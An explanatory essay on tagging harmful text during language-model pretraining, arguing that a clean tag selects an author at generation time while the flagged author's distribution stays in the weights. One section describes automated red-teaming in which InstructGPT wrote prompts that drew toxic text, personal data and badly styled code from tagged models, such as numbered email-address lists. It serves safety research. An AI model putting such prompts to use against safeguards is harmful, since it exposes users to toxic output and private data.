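# Why tagging a language model's training text selects an author but does not remove one

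## Tagged training text and the claim about it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web, by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its predictions fit those documents well. The collection contains plenty of text that no developer wants the finished model to write, such as insults, private addresses and bad code. Some developers delete this text. Others keep it, label text as acceptable or unacceptable, train the model on the text and labels together, and then have the model write only under the "acceptable" label. Labelling can keep most of the insults out of the output, but there is a short argument that the network still contains a model of the person who writes them.

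### Prediction and conditioning

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one in two, the loss is 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.61. Training shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

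Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A next-token predictor is also a probability distribution over texts. It gives every possible text a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The program writes by drawing a token according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text so far, and drawing again.

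The vertical bar in the formula means "given", and the probability is conditioned on whatever is to its right. Suppose a corpus holds 900 encyclopedia articles, none of which open with "lol", and 100 forum posts, 30 of which do. The probability that a text picked at random opens with "lol" is 3 percent, but given that the text is a forum post, it is 30 percent. Conditioning narrows the set of texts being counted without changing the corpus.

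Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use a similar case to explain what a label does for a language model. Their simplified corpus mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model that sees no label has to infer the source f from the words so far, and its prediction is an average over both sources:

p(next token | words so far) = Σ p(next token | words so far, f) · p(f | words so far), summed over f

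A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the second factor, the probability that the text comes from Reddit, and the model continues in that style. If the model receives the source f as an input, this factor drops out and only the prediction for that source remains.

The argument depends on a loose definition of "author" as the process that produced a body of text, treated as a probability distribution over texts. An author can be one person or a website with a million contributors, so Wikipedia and Reddit both count.

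### One document, three ways

Take a short product review with one sentence in it that a developer would rather not see again.

| Version | What stands in the training data |
|---|---|
| Untagged | The kettle arrived on Tuesday. Only an idiot would buy this brand. It boils a litre in three minutes. |
| Tagged | CLEAN The kettle arrived on Tuesday. FLAGGED Only an idiot would buy this brand. CLEAN It boils a litre in three minutes. |
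| Removed | The kettle arrived on Tuesday. It boils a litre in three minutes. |

The capitalised words stand for tags, which are special tokens or labels that mark a property of the text they accompany, such as its source or whether it is harmful. Some researchers call them control tokens. The sentence about idiots is flagged text, and the rest is clean text. Conditional training means training on the second version and then generating under the clean tag, while filtering means training on the third.

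*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tags each sentence or line separately but filters whole documents, dropping any whose average sentence score falls below a threshold. Such a filter would either delete the entire kettle review or keep it with the insult in place. Filtering can also be done without deleting text. For one of its comparison models, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) leaves the harmful documents in the training stream and switches off the loss on all their tokens. This has the same effect as deletion, because the model's weights aren't updated to predict text that carries no loss. Tagging, however, keeps the loss on the flagged sentence.

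### From control codes to harm tags

The best-known early model of this type, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), was designed to let users choose what kind of text they got, not to address harm. Salesforce Research trained the 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, in which each sequence began with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews or one of 45 sections of Reddit. In the notation above, the model learns p(x | c), where c is the code, instead of p(x). Users could add finer codes after the first. Given the code for reviews and a rating of 5.0, the model wrote that a hair product "is the best thing on my hair"; with a rating of 1.0, the same weights produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case.

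Keskar and colleagues also ran the model backwards. Since it gives any text a probability under every code, Bayes' rule turns those probabilities into a ranking of likely sources:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

The probability of each source before looking at the text, p(c), was set equal for all sources because the real proportions favoured the large ones too heavily. For "Global warming is a lie.", the method ranked the Reddit sections for unpopular opinions and for conspiracies highest. Without the full stop, a section for simple explanations came first and the conspiracy section dropped out of the top three, so the method is sensitive to small changes in the text. But it works at all only because the network holds a usable estimate of how each source writes, whichever code the user has chosen.

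Tags for unwanted text followed within a few years. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes two ways of attaching toxicity scores to training text, as raw numbers and as instructions in plain English. Korbak and colleagues used an automatic scorer to judge every sentence or line and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, which cut the rate of undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. Google's PaLM 2 seems to have used a similar method. According to *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, PaLM 2's developers reported using control tokens against toxicity but gave too few details for anyone to reproduce the method.

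Interest in tagging picked up again in 2025. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain in front of it and found that a 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 33 percent less data to match an ordinary model's average test score. They used the tag mainly to help the model learn. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, returned to the problem of harmful text. They inserted a warning token at 5 percent of the positions in unsafe passages and nowhere in safe text, so in their models the absence of a warning serves as the clean tag.

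Work from 2026 varied the method in several ways. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when in training the warning token and related measures begin. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a token for a "quarantine" context and trained a model on documents explaining that AI systems misbehave inside that context and behave normally outside it. Minder and colleagues instead used a special token to mark the voice they wanted, that of a commentator who interrupts ordinary documents to reflect on right and wrong. Castillo and colleagues replaced the pair of good and bad tags with a vocabulary of 844 features, which reach the network through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite.

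### Why developers keep the flagged text

Korbak and colleagues argue against the seemingly simpler option of deleting undesirable text, such as insults, because removing all of it severely handicaps a model and good text is already scarce. How much text a filter removes depends on how strict it is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that the mildest of three toxicity thresholds kept 85 percent of the documents in C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, while the next kept 57 percent and the strictest 22 percent. Filters with a narrower target remove far less. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which uses a list of blocked terms, removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training, and training repeated a little of the remaining text to make up the difference. Minder and colleagues classed 5.5 percent of their 500 billion training tokens as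 harmful. The share of documents removed is only a rough measure of what a model loses, but on these figures, scarcity is a good reason for keeping flagged text only if "flagged" is defined broadly.

The other reason is that a model may need to recognise what it should avoid. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of clean text plus a share of 4chan posts that rose from zero to 25 percent across the series. 4chan is an anonymous forum known for offensive content. As the share grew, the models became steadily better at detecting toxicity, but without further intervention they also wrote more toxic text. When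 the researchers pushed the models' internal activations away from toxicity, those trained on some 4chan data ended up less toxic than the model trained on none. The researchers do not recommend a share as high as 25 percent.

There is similar evidence on harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded after a round of harmless further training on school mathematics. Attacks succeeded 43.8 percent of the time on a model trained only on the safest text, and 38.8 percent of the time on one trained on everything. Sam and colleagues, mostly the same researchers, found that safe-only training was the least safe option for models fresh from pretraining under ordinary sampling. But the attack rate in *Safety Pretraining* fell mostly because harmful passages were rewritten as explanation, refusals and moral lessons, so neither result is an argument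 for keeping the raw text.

A filtered model can be better at recognizing the removed material than this suggests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models trained without a given domain, such as medicine, can still reliably tell that domain from the rest, and that removing single tokens made it easier to train them to refuse questions about it. The paper's explanation is that such a model only has to separate material it has trained on from material it has not. That would not work for toxicity, because the words are familiar and only their use is objectionable. It also does not let developers treat several removed domains differently. The case for keeping flagged text is therefore stronger when the text is flagged for how it uses words than when it is flagged for its subject.

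### The argument

Tagging is meant to produce a model that has learned from the flagged text but does not write text like it. The argument below is against relying on tagging for anything more.

1. The training loss rewards the model for predicting flagged text well when the flagged tag accompanies it.
2. A model that trains successfully therefore learns the distribution of flagged text.
3. Generation under the clean tag selects another distribution to draw from.
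4. Selecting a distribution changes no weights, so what the model learned about the flagged one stays in them.
5. A design that needs this knowledge to be absent from the network therefore does not get what it needs from tagging.

The people who build tagged models would probably accept most of this argument. Korbak and colleagues say they want the model to learn from undesirable content without imitating it, so the first three steps describe their goal. An optimistic forum post, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposes teaching the model the difference between good and bad throughout pretraining, then setting the probability of the opening "bad" tag to zero when the model writes. The fourth step is no objection for anyone who cares only about output, and it may even be an advantage if the model needs to recognize undesirable content.

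In this literature, Maini and colleagues come closest to supporting the fourth step with their slogan that "alignment is *not* unlearning". They mean that training a finished model to behave well redirects or suppresses what it learned earlier but does not delete it. But they are criticizing this later training, and they offer tags as part of the remedy, so extending the slogan to tags would take further argument.

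The phrase "trains successfully" in the second step also depends on an unstated assumption about how closely a finite network fits text that may be a small part of its training data. The argument leaves unclear what it means for weights to hold a distribution that nobody prompts the model to use, and how thoroughly something must be missing before it counts as absent.

The fifth step matters most for human-blind designs, which are proposed AI systems whose developers keep them from learning a model of human beings. If developers train such a system on human writing under one tag and let it write only under another, it will still have learned to predict human beings by minimizing the loss.

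## Why the training loss teaches the distribution behind every tag

For an ideal model, the first two steps of the argument follow from the formula for the average loss over a tagged corpus. The formula also gives how much predicting flagged text well lowers that loss. When flagged text is rare, the reduction is tiny, and a real network may predict flagged text much worse than an ideal model would.

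### The loss, tag by tag

Let P(t) be the share of the corpus that carries tag t, and let P(x | t) be the author behind that tag, as a distribution over texts. Let q(x | t) be the probability that the model gives to text x after the tag. The average loss is

L(q) = Σ P(t) · Σ P(x | t) · [−log q(x | t)]

where the first sum runs over tags and the second over texts. Adding and subtracting log P(x | t) inside the brackets splits the inner sum into two parts:

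L(q) = Σ P(t) · [ H(P(x | t)) + KL(P(x | t) ‖ q(x | t)) ], summed over t

From here on, logarithms are base 2, so the loss is in bits. A token to which the model assigned a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the loss, instead of 0.69 with natural logarithms.

H is the entropy, −Σ P log P, which is the average loss of a predictor that knows the author's distribution exactly. The entropy is zero for an author who always writes the same sentence. If an author picks each word by tossing a coin between two candidates, the entropy is one bit per word, and training cannot push the loss on that author's text any lower. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/q), which is the extra loss from predicting with q when the text comes from P.

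The divergence is never negative, because ln u ≤ u − 1 for any positive number u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = q/P for each text and averaging over P gives −KL ≤ Σq − ΣP, where the sums cover every text the author can write. (This uses natural logarithms, which change the unit of KL but not its sign.) The values of P add up to one and those of q to at most one, so KL is at least zero, and it is zero only when q and P agree everywhere. An ideal model can choose its distribution under each tag independently, so the lowest possible loss requires q(x | t) = P(x | t) for every tag that occurs in the corpus. A tag's frequency affects how much a mistake under that tag adds to the loss, but not which distribution minimizes it.

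The divergence also grows without limit as q approaches zero for anything the author writes, so a model can't lower its loss by imitating only the milder half of the flagged text.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, make the same calculation for ordinary pretraining, where no tag identifies the speaker. They conclude that a pretrained model approaches the distribution of human writing "in the idealized limit" of representative data and full convergence. If a model matched human text perfectly, its average loss on human text would equal its average loss on text it had written itself. They found that the two losses were nearly equal for pretrained models but far apart for models further trained as assistants. Near-equality is necessary for a good fit but not sufficient, and because the losses are averaged over all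 speakers, a model could have learned a minority of them badly without the averages showing it.

In the formula, P(x | t) is the distribution of the text in the corpus that the labeller gave tag t. In the toxicity experiments of Korbak and colleagues, the cut-off for the "bad" tag was a toxicity probability of 0.00056. A threshold that low must catch a lot of text that few readers would object to, so the author behind their "bad" tag is probably much milder than the name suggests. Their tags also change from sentence to sentence, so every distribution in the formula also depends on the preceding text, and the model learns, for example, what a flagged sentence looks like in the middle of a kettle review.

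The tag's name plays no part in the formula, where t is only an index. Gao and colleagues tested this, in effect, by replacing each web domain with a random string. The average test score was 56.7 with both the real domains and the strings, so grouping the documents by source was enough to produce that score. Anything a model learns about badness from a tag called "bad" comes from the text that carries the tag.

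### What filtering changes

For a corpus with two tags, the loss is

L(q) = P(clean) · [H(clean) + KL(clean)] + P(flagged) · [H(flagged) + KL(flagged)]

Filtering deletes the second term of the loss. The remaining loss does not depend on q(x | flagged), so every distribution under the flagged tag fits the training data equally well. If someone typed the tag anyway, the output would depend on the network's random starting weights and on what it had generalized from clean text. Filtering thus removes the pressure to learn the flagged author, but the model may still learn about that author from clean text that describes or quotes insults. An imperfect filter also leaves some flagged sentences in the training data, where the model learns them as part of the clean author.

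Korbak and colleagues tried other training objectives that fall between keeping flagged text and deleting it. One of them, reward-weighted regression, multiplies the training signal from each sentence by a factor that shrinks as the sentence gets worse. With their settings for toxicity, a sentence scored as certainly toxic still keeps e⁻¹, or 37 percent, of the weight of a harmless one. Another, unlikelihood training, rewards the model for giving each token of a flagged sentence a low probability. The optimum is no longer the flagged author's distribution, but a network can lower the probability of an insult only if it represents that an insult is likely at that point. Among these methods, only filtering out flagged text gives the model no reason to represent it.

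If the model has to predict the tags as well as the text, the loss gains a term equal to the entropy of the tags plus the divergence between their true frequencies and the model's estimate. By the same reasoning as before, this term is lowest when q(t) = P(t). The model then also learns the prior over authors, the probability of each author before it has read any of the text.

Developers differ on whether to train the model to predict the tags themselves. Korbak and colleagues include the tags in the predicted sequence, so their models learn how likely the next sentence is to be a bad one, given everything before it. As written, the CTRL loss from Keskar and colleagues takes the control code as given and doesn't train the model to predict it, so they had to supply p(c) themselves when they ran the model backwards to rank likely sources. Gao and colleagues leave the tags out of the loss because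 training on them slightly hurt performance on later tasks in preliminary experiments. This choice doesn't change the flagged term, so training pushes the model just as strongly to learn the author behind a tag even if the model never predicts the tag.

### Two authors and one cruel word

Suppose flagged text makes up 10 percent of a corpus, and a model has to predict only whether the next word is cruel. The clean author uses a cruel word with probability 0.05 and the flagged author with probability 0.8. Each word has its own tag, and the surrounding words don't help with the prediction. The table compares the losses of three models in bits per word.

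| Model | Probability of a cruel word, clean tag | Probability of a cruel word, flagged tag | Loss on clean words | Loss on flagged words | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns both authors | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.286 | 0.722 | 0.330 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 2.439 | 0.544 |
| Writes like the clean author under both tags | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.286 | 3.472 | 0.605 |

A model that ignores the tag does best by predicting the overall rate of cruel words, which is 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.125. Using the tag lowers its best achievable loss from 0.544 to 0.330 bits per word, a reduction of about 0.21.

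The model in the last row is the one a developer might hope to get from tagging, since it knows only the clean author. It has the highest loss of the three. All of its excess comes from the flagged term, where the divergence is

KL = 0.8 · log(0.8 / 0.05) + 0.2 · log(0.2 / 0.95) ≈ 2.75 bits per flagged word

Averaged over the whole corpus, that is 0.275 bits per word, and this pushes the network to learn the flagged author. If the developer had filtered the corpus instead, the first and last models in the table would have the same loss, 0.286 bits, so training could not favor one over the other.

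The 0.21-bit reduction in loss depends on giving every word its own tag. A tag that marks a tenth of the text carries at most 0.47 bits, the entropy of a choice with odds of nine to one. If one tag covers a hundred-word passage, reading it can reduce the loss by at most 0.47 bits over the passage, because a model without the tag can soon infer the author from the words. Predicting every passage as the clean author would write it raises the loss by an average of 27.5 bits per hundred words across clean and flagged passages, and this increase has no such limit. A model can infer that the flagged author is writing only if it has learned how that author writes. Most of the pressure to learn the flagged author therefore comes from the flagged text itself and would exist without tags, though the tag adds a reliable way to select that author.

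Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured how much tags lower the loss under controlled conditions. They generated sentences from artificial grammars with five levels of rules and two versions of the rules at each level, which makes 32 possible grammars. Depending on the model, the tags revealed which version was used at none, one, three or all five of the levels. For the tagged models, half of the training sentences had blanks in place of tags, and the loss covered only the text. The tagged models had a substantially lower loss than models trained without tags when the tag was present at test time, and about the same loss on average when it was absent.

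This fits the formula, in which a tag lowers the loss only where the model can read it. It also supports the second step of the argument fairly directly, since a tag can help only if the network has learned different distributions for different tags. But every grammar in the experiment had the same share of the data, whereas flagged text is usually in the minority.

### When the flagged author is rare

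If flagged text makes up 0.1 percent of the corpus instead of 10 percent, writing like the clean author under the flagged tag in the two-author example still adds 2.75 bits of loss per flagged word, but the added loss averaged over the corpus falls to about 0.003 bits per word. Shares this small are realistic. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1 percent of the training tokens of OLMo 2, an open family of language models.

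The minimum of the loss has not moved, but training reaches it by many small steps, and each step depends on the slope of the loss. The slope with respect to the model's log-odds (in natural logarithms) for a cruel word under the flagged tag is P(flagged) · (q − 0.8). For a model that starts out writing like the clean author, that is −0.075 when flagged text has a 10 percent share and −0.00075 when it has a 0.1 percent share. At the smaller share, the pull towards the flagged author is a hundred times weaker, and it competes with everything else the same weights are used for.

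The training pressure also weakens as the imitation improves, because nearly all of the reduction in loss comes from getting the author roughly right. If the true probability of cruel words under the flagged tag is 0.8 and the model gives them 0.7, the error adds only 0.0037 bits per word to the average loss when 10 percent of the text is flagged, and a hundredth of that when 0.1 percent is.

The second step of the argument therefore has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that the model learns the full distribution behind every tag. This is true at the optimum and requires enough data and capacity, so how close a given network comes to it depends on both. The weak form is that training rewards the model for approximating each distribution, in proportion to how often its tag occurs. This is true of any network trained on this loss, however small and however early in training.

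For the amount of data there is a theorem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, study models that fit data given a source label. They measure error by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts, and which lies between 0 and 1. With n training examples, the error averaged over labels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

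3 · √[ (log N + log(1/δ)) / n ]

where N measures how large a family of distributions the model can express. The average weights each label by its frequency, and that matters a great deal for rare ones. Suppose the theorem guarantees an average error of at most 0.01. The error for a label on 10 percent of the data can then be no more than 0.1. For a label on 0.1 percent, the same division gives 10, which rules out nothing because the distance can't exceed 1. A model can satisfy the guarantee and have a hopeless picture of its rarest author. The theorem also assumes that the true distribution is among those the model can express, so it leaves out any shortage of capacity.

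The same theory also gives a reason to expect better, because sources usually have a lot in common and the model needs to learn the shared part only once. In the cases that Wang and colleagues work out, the error bound for one model trained on K sources together is the bound for separate models multiplied by √[1 − β(K − 1)/K], where β is the similarity between the sources, from 0 to 1. With a similarity of 0.9, this factor is 0.74 for two sources and approaches 0.32 as the number of sources grows. These are ratios of upper bounds, not actual errors, and the supporting experiments used simulated data and image generators, not language models.

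Still, the idea carries over to text. A person who insults strangers online uses the same grammar as everybody else and mostly the same words. The network learns this shared language from the clean text and only the differences from the flagged text. So a rare author is easier to learn than their share of the training text suggests, and filtering removes less of that author than one might think.

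### What a full network leaves out

A network can also store only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of those facts the weights stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared a thousand times during training, and about one bit when it appeared a hundred times.

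They then mixed the useful biographies with junk. Only an eighth of the training tokens came from the useful set, with each fact still appearing a hundred times. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or never. The amount of useful knowledge stored in the weights could fall by a factor of 20. With a special token in front of every useful biography, it fell only by a factor of two. According to a footnote, marking the junk instead also works. When the junk repeatedly described only a thousand people, it did no harm even without a tag.

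This result is compatible with the second step, even though the network stored almost none of the facts in the junk. Those facts were particulars that nobody could have predicted, such as the birth date of someone who appeared once. The network could still learn what a junk biography looks like in general, including its stock sentences and its spread of plausible dates, and the loss rewards it for doing so. The experiment measured only stored facts, so it leaves open how well the models captured these general patterns. It does show that tags affect how a network divides its capacity among sources, because tagging the junk helped the network store more of everything else.

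Allen-Zhu and Li think that the model discovers which sources are rich in knowledge and favours them. Gao and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation of their own results, along with the possibility that tags lead to better-organized representations, but they do not decide between the two. They also kept only the most common 0.2 percent of web domains as tags, which covered about 42 percent of the documents, and replaced all others with "unknown". The average score fell from 56.7 to 56.4. They take this as a sign that rare tags help too, but they trained each version only once, so a difference of 0.3 is weak evidence.

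Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text, without tags, and varied their share of the mix. A model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies to learn recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 percent of the mix or less, and it improved steadily only above 30 percent. At a 20 percent share, recall was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. For a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, recall rose from almost nothing at a 30 percent share to 80 percent at a 40 percent share. So a network may never learn rare material in any practical amount of training, rather than just learning it late.

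Their explanation is that a network short of capacity allocates it as in the knapsack problem, putting each bit where it lowers the average loss most. Using a bit to store a fact that appears with frequency f lowers the average loss by f. If the same bit would lower the loss more on web text, the network doesn't store the fact. How often each fact recurs therefore matters much more than the total volume of the source. In one experiment, discarding half of the biographies and repeating the rest more often raised recall from near zero to 37 percent.

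The same reasoning gives a threshold below which a model of capacity M does not learn a fact:

f(threshold) ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here α is the exponent for how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.28, which predicts that the threshold falls as the 1.28th power of model size. They measured a power of 1.15, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They found a similar trend in the released Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in the training data.

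The knapsack argument suggests that storing a flagged author's general habits saves more per bit than storing a list of birth dates. In the two-author example, the rate of cruel words is a single number that helps predict every flagged word. Suppose it takes 20 bits to store. If 0.1 percent of the words are flagged, storing the rate saves 0.00275 bits per word of the corpus, or about 0.00014 for each bit of storage. Storing a fact that comes up once in a million words saves 0.000001 for each bit of storage. The figure of 20 bits is a guess, but the rate would still save more per bit if it took 100 times as much storage. A network with little spare capacity should therefore learn a rare author's tone and favourite insults long before it learns whom the author has insulted.

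Habits have thresholds too, though. Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden jump when the rare material was the skill of computing the slope of a line through two points. A complicated trait, such as a consistent set of grudges that explains what an author will say about a new subject, might take many more bits and come up less often than a taste for one kind of word. Gu and colleagues also expect that a varied source would show no single jump, because each piece has its own threshold.

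The second step is then a matter of degree. A network learns a rare author piece by piece, roughly in order of how much each piece reduces the loss relative to the capacity it uses, and a larger network learns more of the pieces. Rarity is therefore a poor safeguard for a design that needs the flagged author to be absent. A share of flagged text that leaves almost no trace in a small test model may be enough for a model ten times its size to learn the author, and a developer who checked only the small model would not find out.

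## How a tag selects an author when the model writes

Suppose the trained network predicts both clean and flagged text closely. The developer wants only clean text, so the program that runs the model puts the clean tag first and lets the model continue from there. The network processes the tag like any other token. The tag changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, while the weights stay as they were at the end of training.

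### From the tag to the text

To generate a kettle review, the program gives the network a start-of-document marker and the clean tag, then draws a first token, perhaps "The". It draws the second token given the marker, the tag and "The". The probability of the whole text is still a product of next-token probabilities, but each factor is now also conditioned on the tag, so the tag can influence the text as long as it stays in the network's context. Every factor after the first is also conditioned on the text so far, which grows with each token.

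Bayes' rule tells us which texts the tag makes more likely. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, treats alignment in general as conditioning a model on evidence about what people want, and conditional training as one way of doing so. For a single tag, the rule is

p(x | clean) = p(clean | x) · p(x) / p(clean)

A labeller with a fixed threshold sets p(clean | x) to either 1 or 0. If 90 percent of the corpus is clean, selecting the clean tag makes every clean text 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely as before, and every flagged text impossible. The clean author therefore produces the clean texts in their old proportions. If the tags cover whole texts, an ideal model trained on a perfectly filtered corpus would write the same way.

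Most programs also adjust the probabilities before drawing a token. Korbak and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and then drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 90 percent of the probability. In the two-author example, these settings lower the clean author's rate of cruel words from 5 percent to zero, because the harmless alternative alone holds more than 90 percent of the probability. The flagged author's rate rises from 80 to 88 percent. Having only two options exaggerates the effect, but any score for generated text depends on the sampling settings as well as the tag.

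### Good and bad tags in small models

Korbak and colleagues published their experiments in 2023. Each model had 124 million parameters, used the GPT-2 small architecture, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. They used three tasks, each with its own automatic scorer.

| Task | Training text | What the scorer measures | What gets the "good" tag | Tags the program blocks during writing |
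|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a general text collection | Probability that a sentence is toxic | Sentences scoring no more than 0.00056 | Both |
| Avoid personal data | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items, per character | Sentences with none | Both |
| Follow Python's style guide | 1.5 million files from GitHub | Breaches of the guide, per character | Lines with none | "Bad" only |

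They found that tagging every sentence or line worked substantially better than tagging each document once, as CTRL does. To test a finished model, they generated 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens and scored them with the same scorer. Models trained with tags began each text from the "good" tag.

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the tagged one, about 13 times lower. Measures of the worst outputs fell by a similar factor. The scores of the tagged and filtered models were still falling when training ended. Filtering beat tagging only on code style. A weakness of this test is that the same classifier labelled the training text and graded the output. If it misjudged a kind of insult as harmless, it would have tagged that insult "good" in training and also missed it in the model's output.

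Korbak and colleagues assessed how much each method reduced general ability by measuring how well the models predicted text written by GPT-3, a much larger model, or, for code, by the related model Codex. Tagging gave the best trade-off between general ability and low toxicity. On personal data and code, filtering reduced ability more than any other method. Tagged models were slightly better than ordinary ones at guessing the last word of a passage.

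The other measures favour tagging less clearly. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the models from the toxicity experiment averaged 72.1 with ordinary pretraining, 71.4 with tags and 71.0 with filtering. In the personal-data experiment, the corresponding averages were 72.1, 72.5 and 71.4. Most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On a set of programming problems, filtering did at least as well as tagging. In the toxicity and personal-data experiments, the models with tags used a less varied vocabulary than ordinary models, as one would expect if the tag restricts them to part of the corpus.

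Tags worked better the earlier they appeared in training. On personal data, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better. When Korbak and colleagues trained a model normally on the first half of the data and used the scorer only for the second half, the best result was 0.0018. A tag introduced late is a new token with no learned meaning, and the network has to link it to authors it already models without it. In these runs, performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after the tags appeared.

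### Prompts that work against the tag

Users of a language model usually supply part of the text, and their part can counteract the tag. To measure this effect, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write prompts meant to draw out offensive text, personal data or bad code. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT read four earlier prompts, drawn with a preference for those that had worked best, and wrote 20 new ones. The researchers scored each prompt by its average over 512 continuations, and they ran the whole procedure ten times for each model. The program placed the "good" tag before the prompt and blocked the "bad" tag during the reply.

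After ten rounds, the tagged models' average score on toxicity and personal data was still up to ten times lower than the ordinary models'. But the average kept rising each round for every method, with no clear plateau. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of flagged sentences, resisted the toxicity prompts best and the personal-data prompts worst.

Tagging looks less effective when judged by the most successful single prompts than by the averages. For toxicity, the best prompt against the ordinary model scored 0.96 and the best against the tagged model scored 0.16. For personal data, the tagged model scored higher, at 0.058 compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. The prompts that reached 0.058 were lists of numbered email addresses, which the model presumably continued. For code, the tagged model also scored higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.41, but that score also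 counts the prompt, and the highest-scoring prompt was itself a line of badly styled code.

The list of addresses is also a hard case for the theory. In training, a "good" tag never came before a sentence in which the scorer had found an address. The probability of any continuation, given the "good" tag and the list, is therefore zero divided by zero. The training loss doesn't determine what the model should write in this case, so whatever it writes comes from generalization.

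### Why the program blocks the tags

These models also learned to predict the tags, so after finishing a sentence, a model may produce the "bad" tag and continue writing as the flagged author.

The effect of an opening tag can fade quickly if the model draws its own tags after it. Suppose a tenth of the sentences in a corpus are flagged, and they cluster, so that a sentence is flagged 5 percent of the time after a clean one and 55 percent of the time after a flagged one. If a model starts with the clean tag and then draws its own, its second sentence is flagged with a probability of 5 percent, its third with 7.5 percent and its fourth with 8.75 percent. The probability approaches the corpus rate of 10 percent, and the gap between them halves with each sentence.

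Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of tags to zero while the model wrote. For code, they blocked only the "bad" tag. Suppose that, at the end of a line, the model assigns a probability of 60 percent to "good", 39 percent to "bad" and 1 percent to continuing without a tag. Removing "bad" and scaling up the rest raises "good" to 98 percent. Nearly every line then gets a fresh "good" tag, so the model draws it from the clean author's distribution for that point in the file. The program deletes the tags from the finished code.

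For toxicity and personal data, Korbak and colleagues blocked both tags, so after the first sentence the model can only continue without a tag. The model was trained on some untagged sentences, because they left the tag off 1 percent of the training sentences. (They found that this made the models slightly better at predicting untagged text by GPT-3.) But they picked those sentences at random, so the untagged sentences are a mixture of good and bad ones.

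With both tags blocked, an ideal model would write its second sentence from this mixture, averaging over the two tags as a model without labels averages over Wikipedia and Reddit. The result would be the same as letting the model choose its tags and deleting them afterwards. In the example, 5 percent of sentences would still be the flagged kind, but no tag would mark them.

The trained models still scored far below the ordinary one on toxicity, even though the samples were long enough for several sentences. This may be because a good sentence on the web seldom leads to a toxic one, or because the network had so few untagged sentences to learn from that the opening tag affected more of the text than it should have. The results do not show which explanation is right. If the second is, blocking both tags does help a real network, because a "bad" tag would otherwise stay visible for the rest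 of the text and push every later sentence towards the flagged author. Putting a new "good" tag before every sentence would be safer in theory, and it is close to what happened with code.

Even that method is imperfect, because the program blocks the flagged tag one sentence at a time without looking ahead. Suppose a review can open with either of two clean sentences, equally likely under the clean tag. "The kettle works" is followed by another clean sentence 99 percent of the time, and "I have one thing to say to anyone who bought this" only 30 percent of the time. Among texts in the corpus whose first two sentences are both clean, 23 percent begin with the second opening (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.99)). The program will begin with it half of the time, since the opening itself is clean, and will then have to continue cleanly from a sentence that usually precedes an insult. Safe Beam Search, which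 Maini and colleagues use with their warning token, addresses this by comparing several continuations and keeping those least likely to lead to the token.

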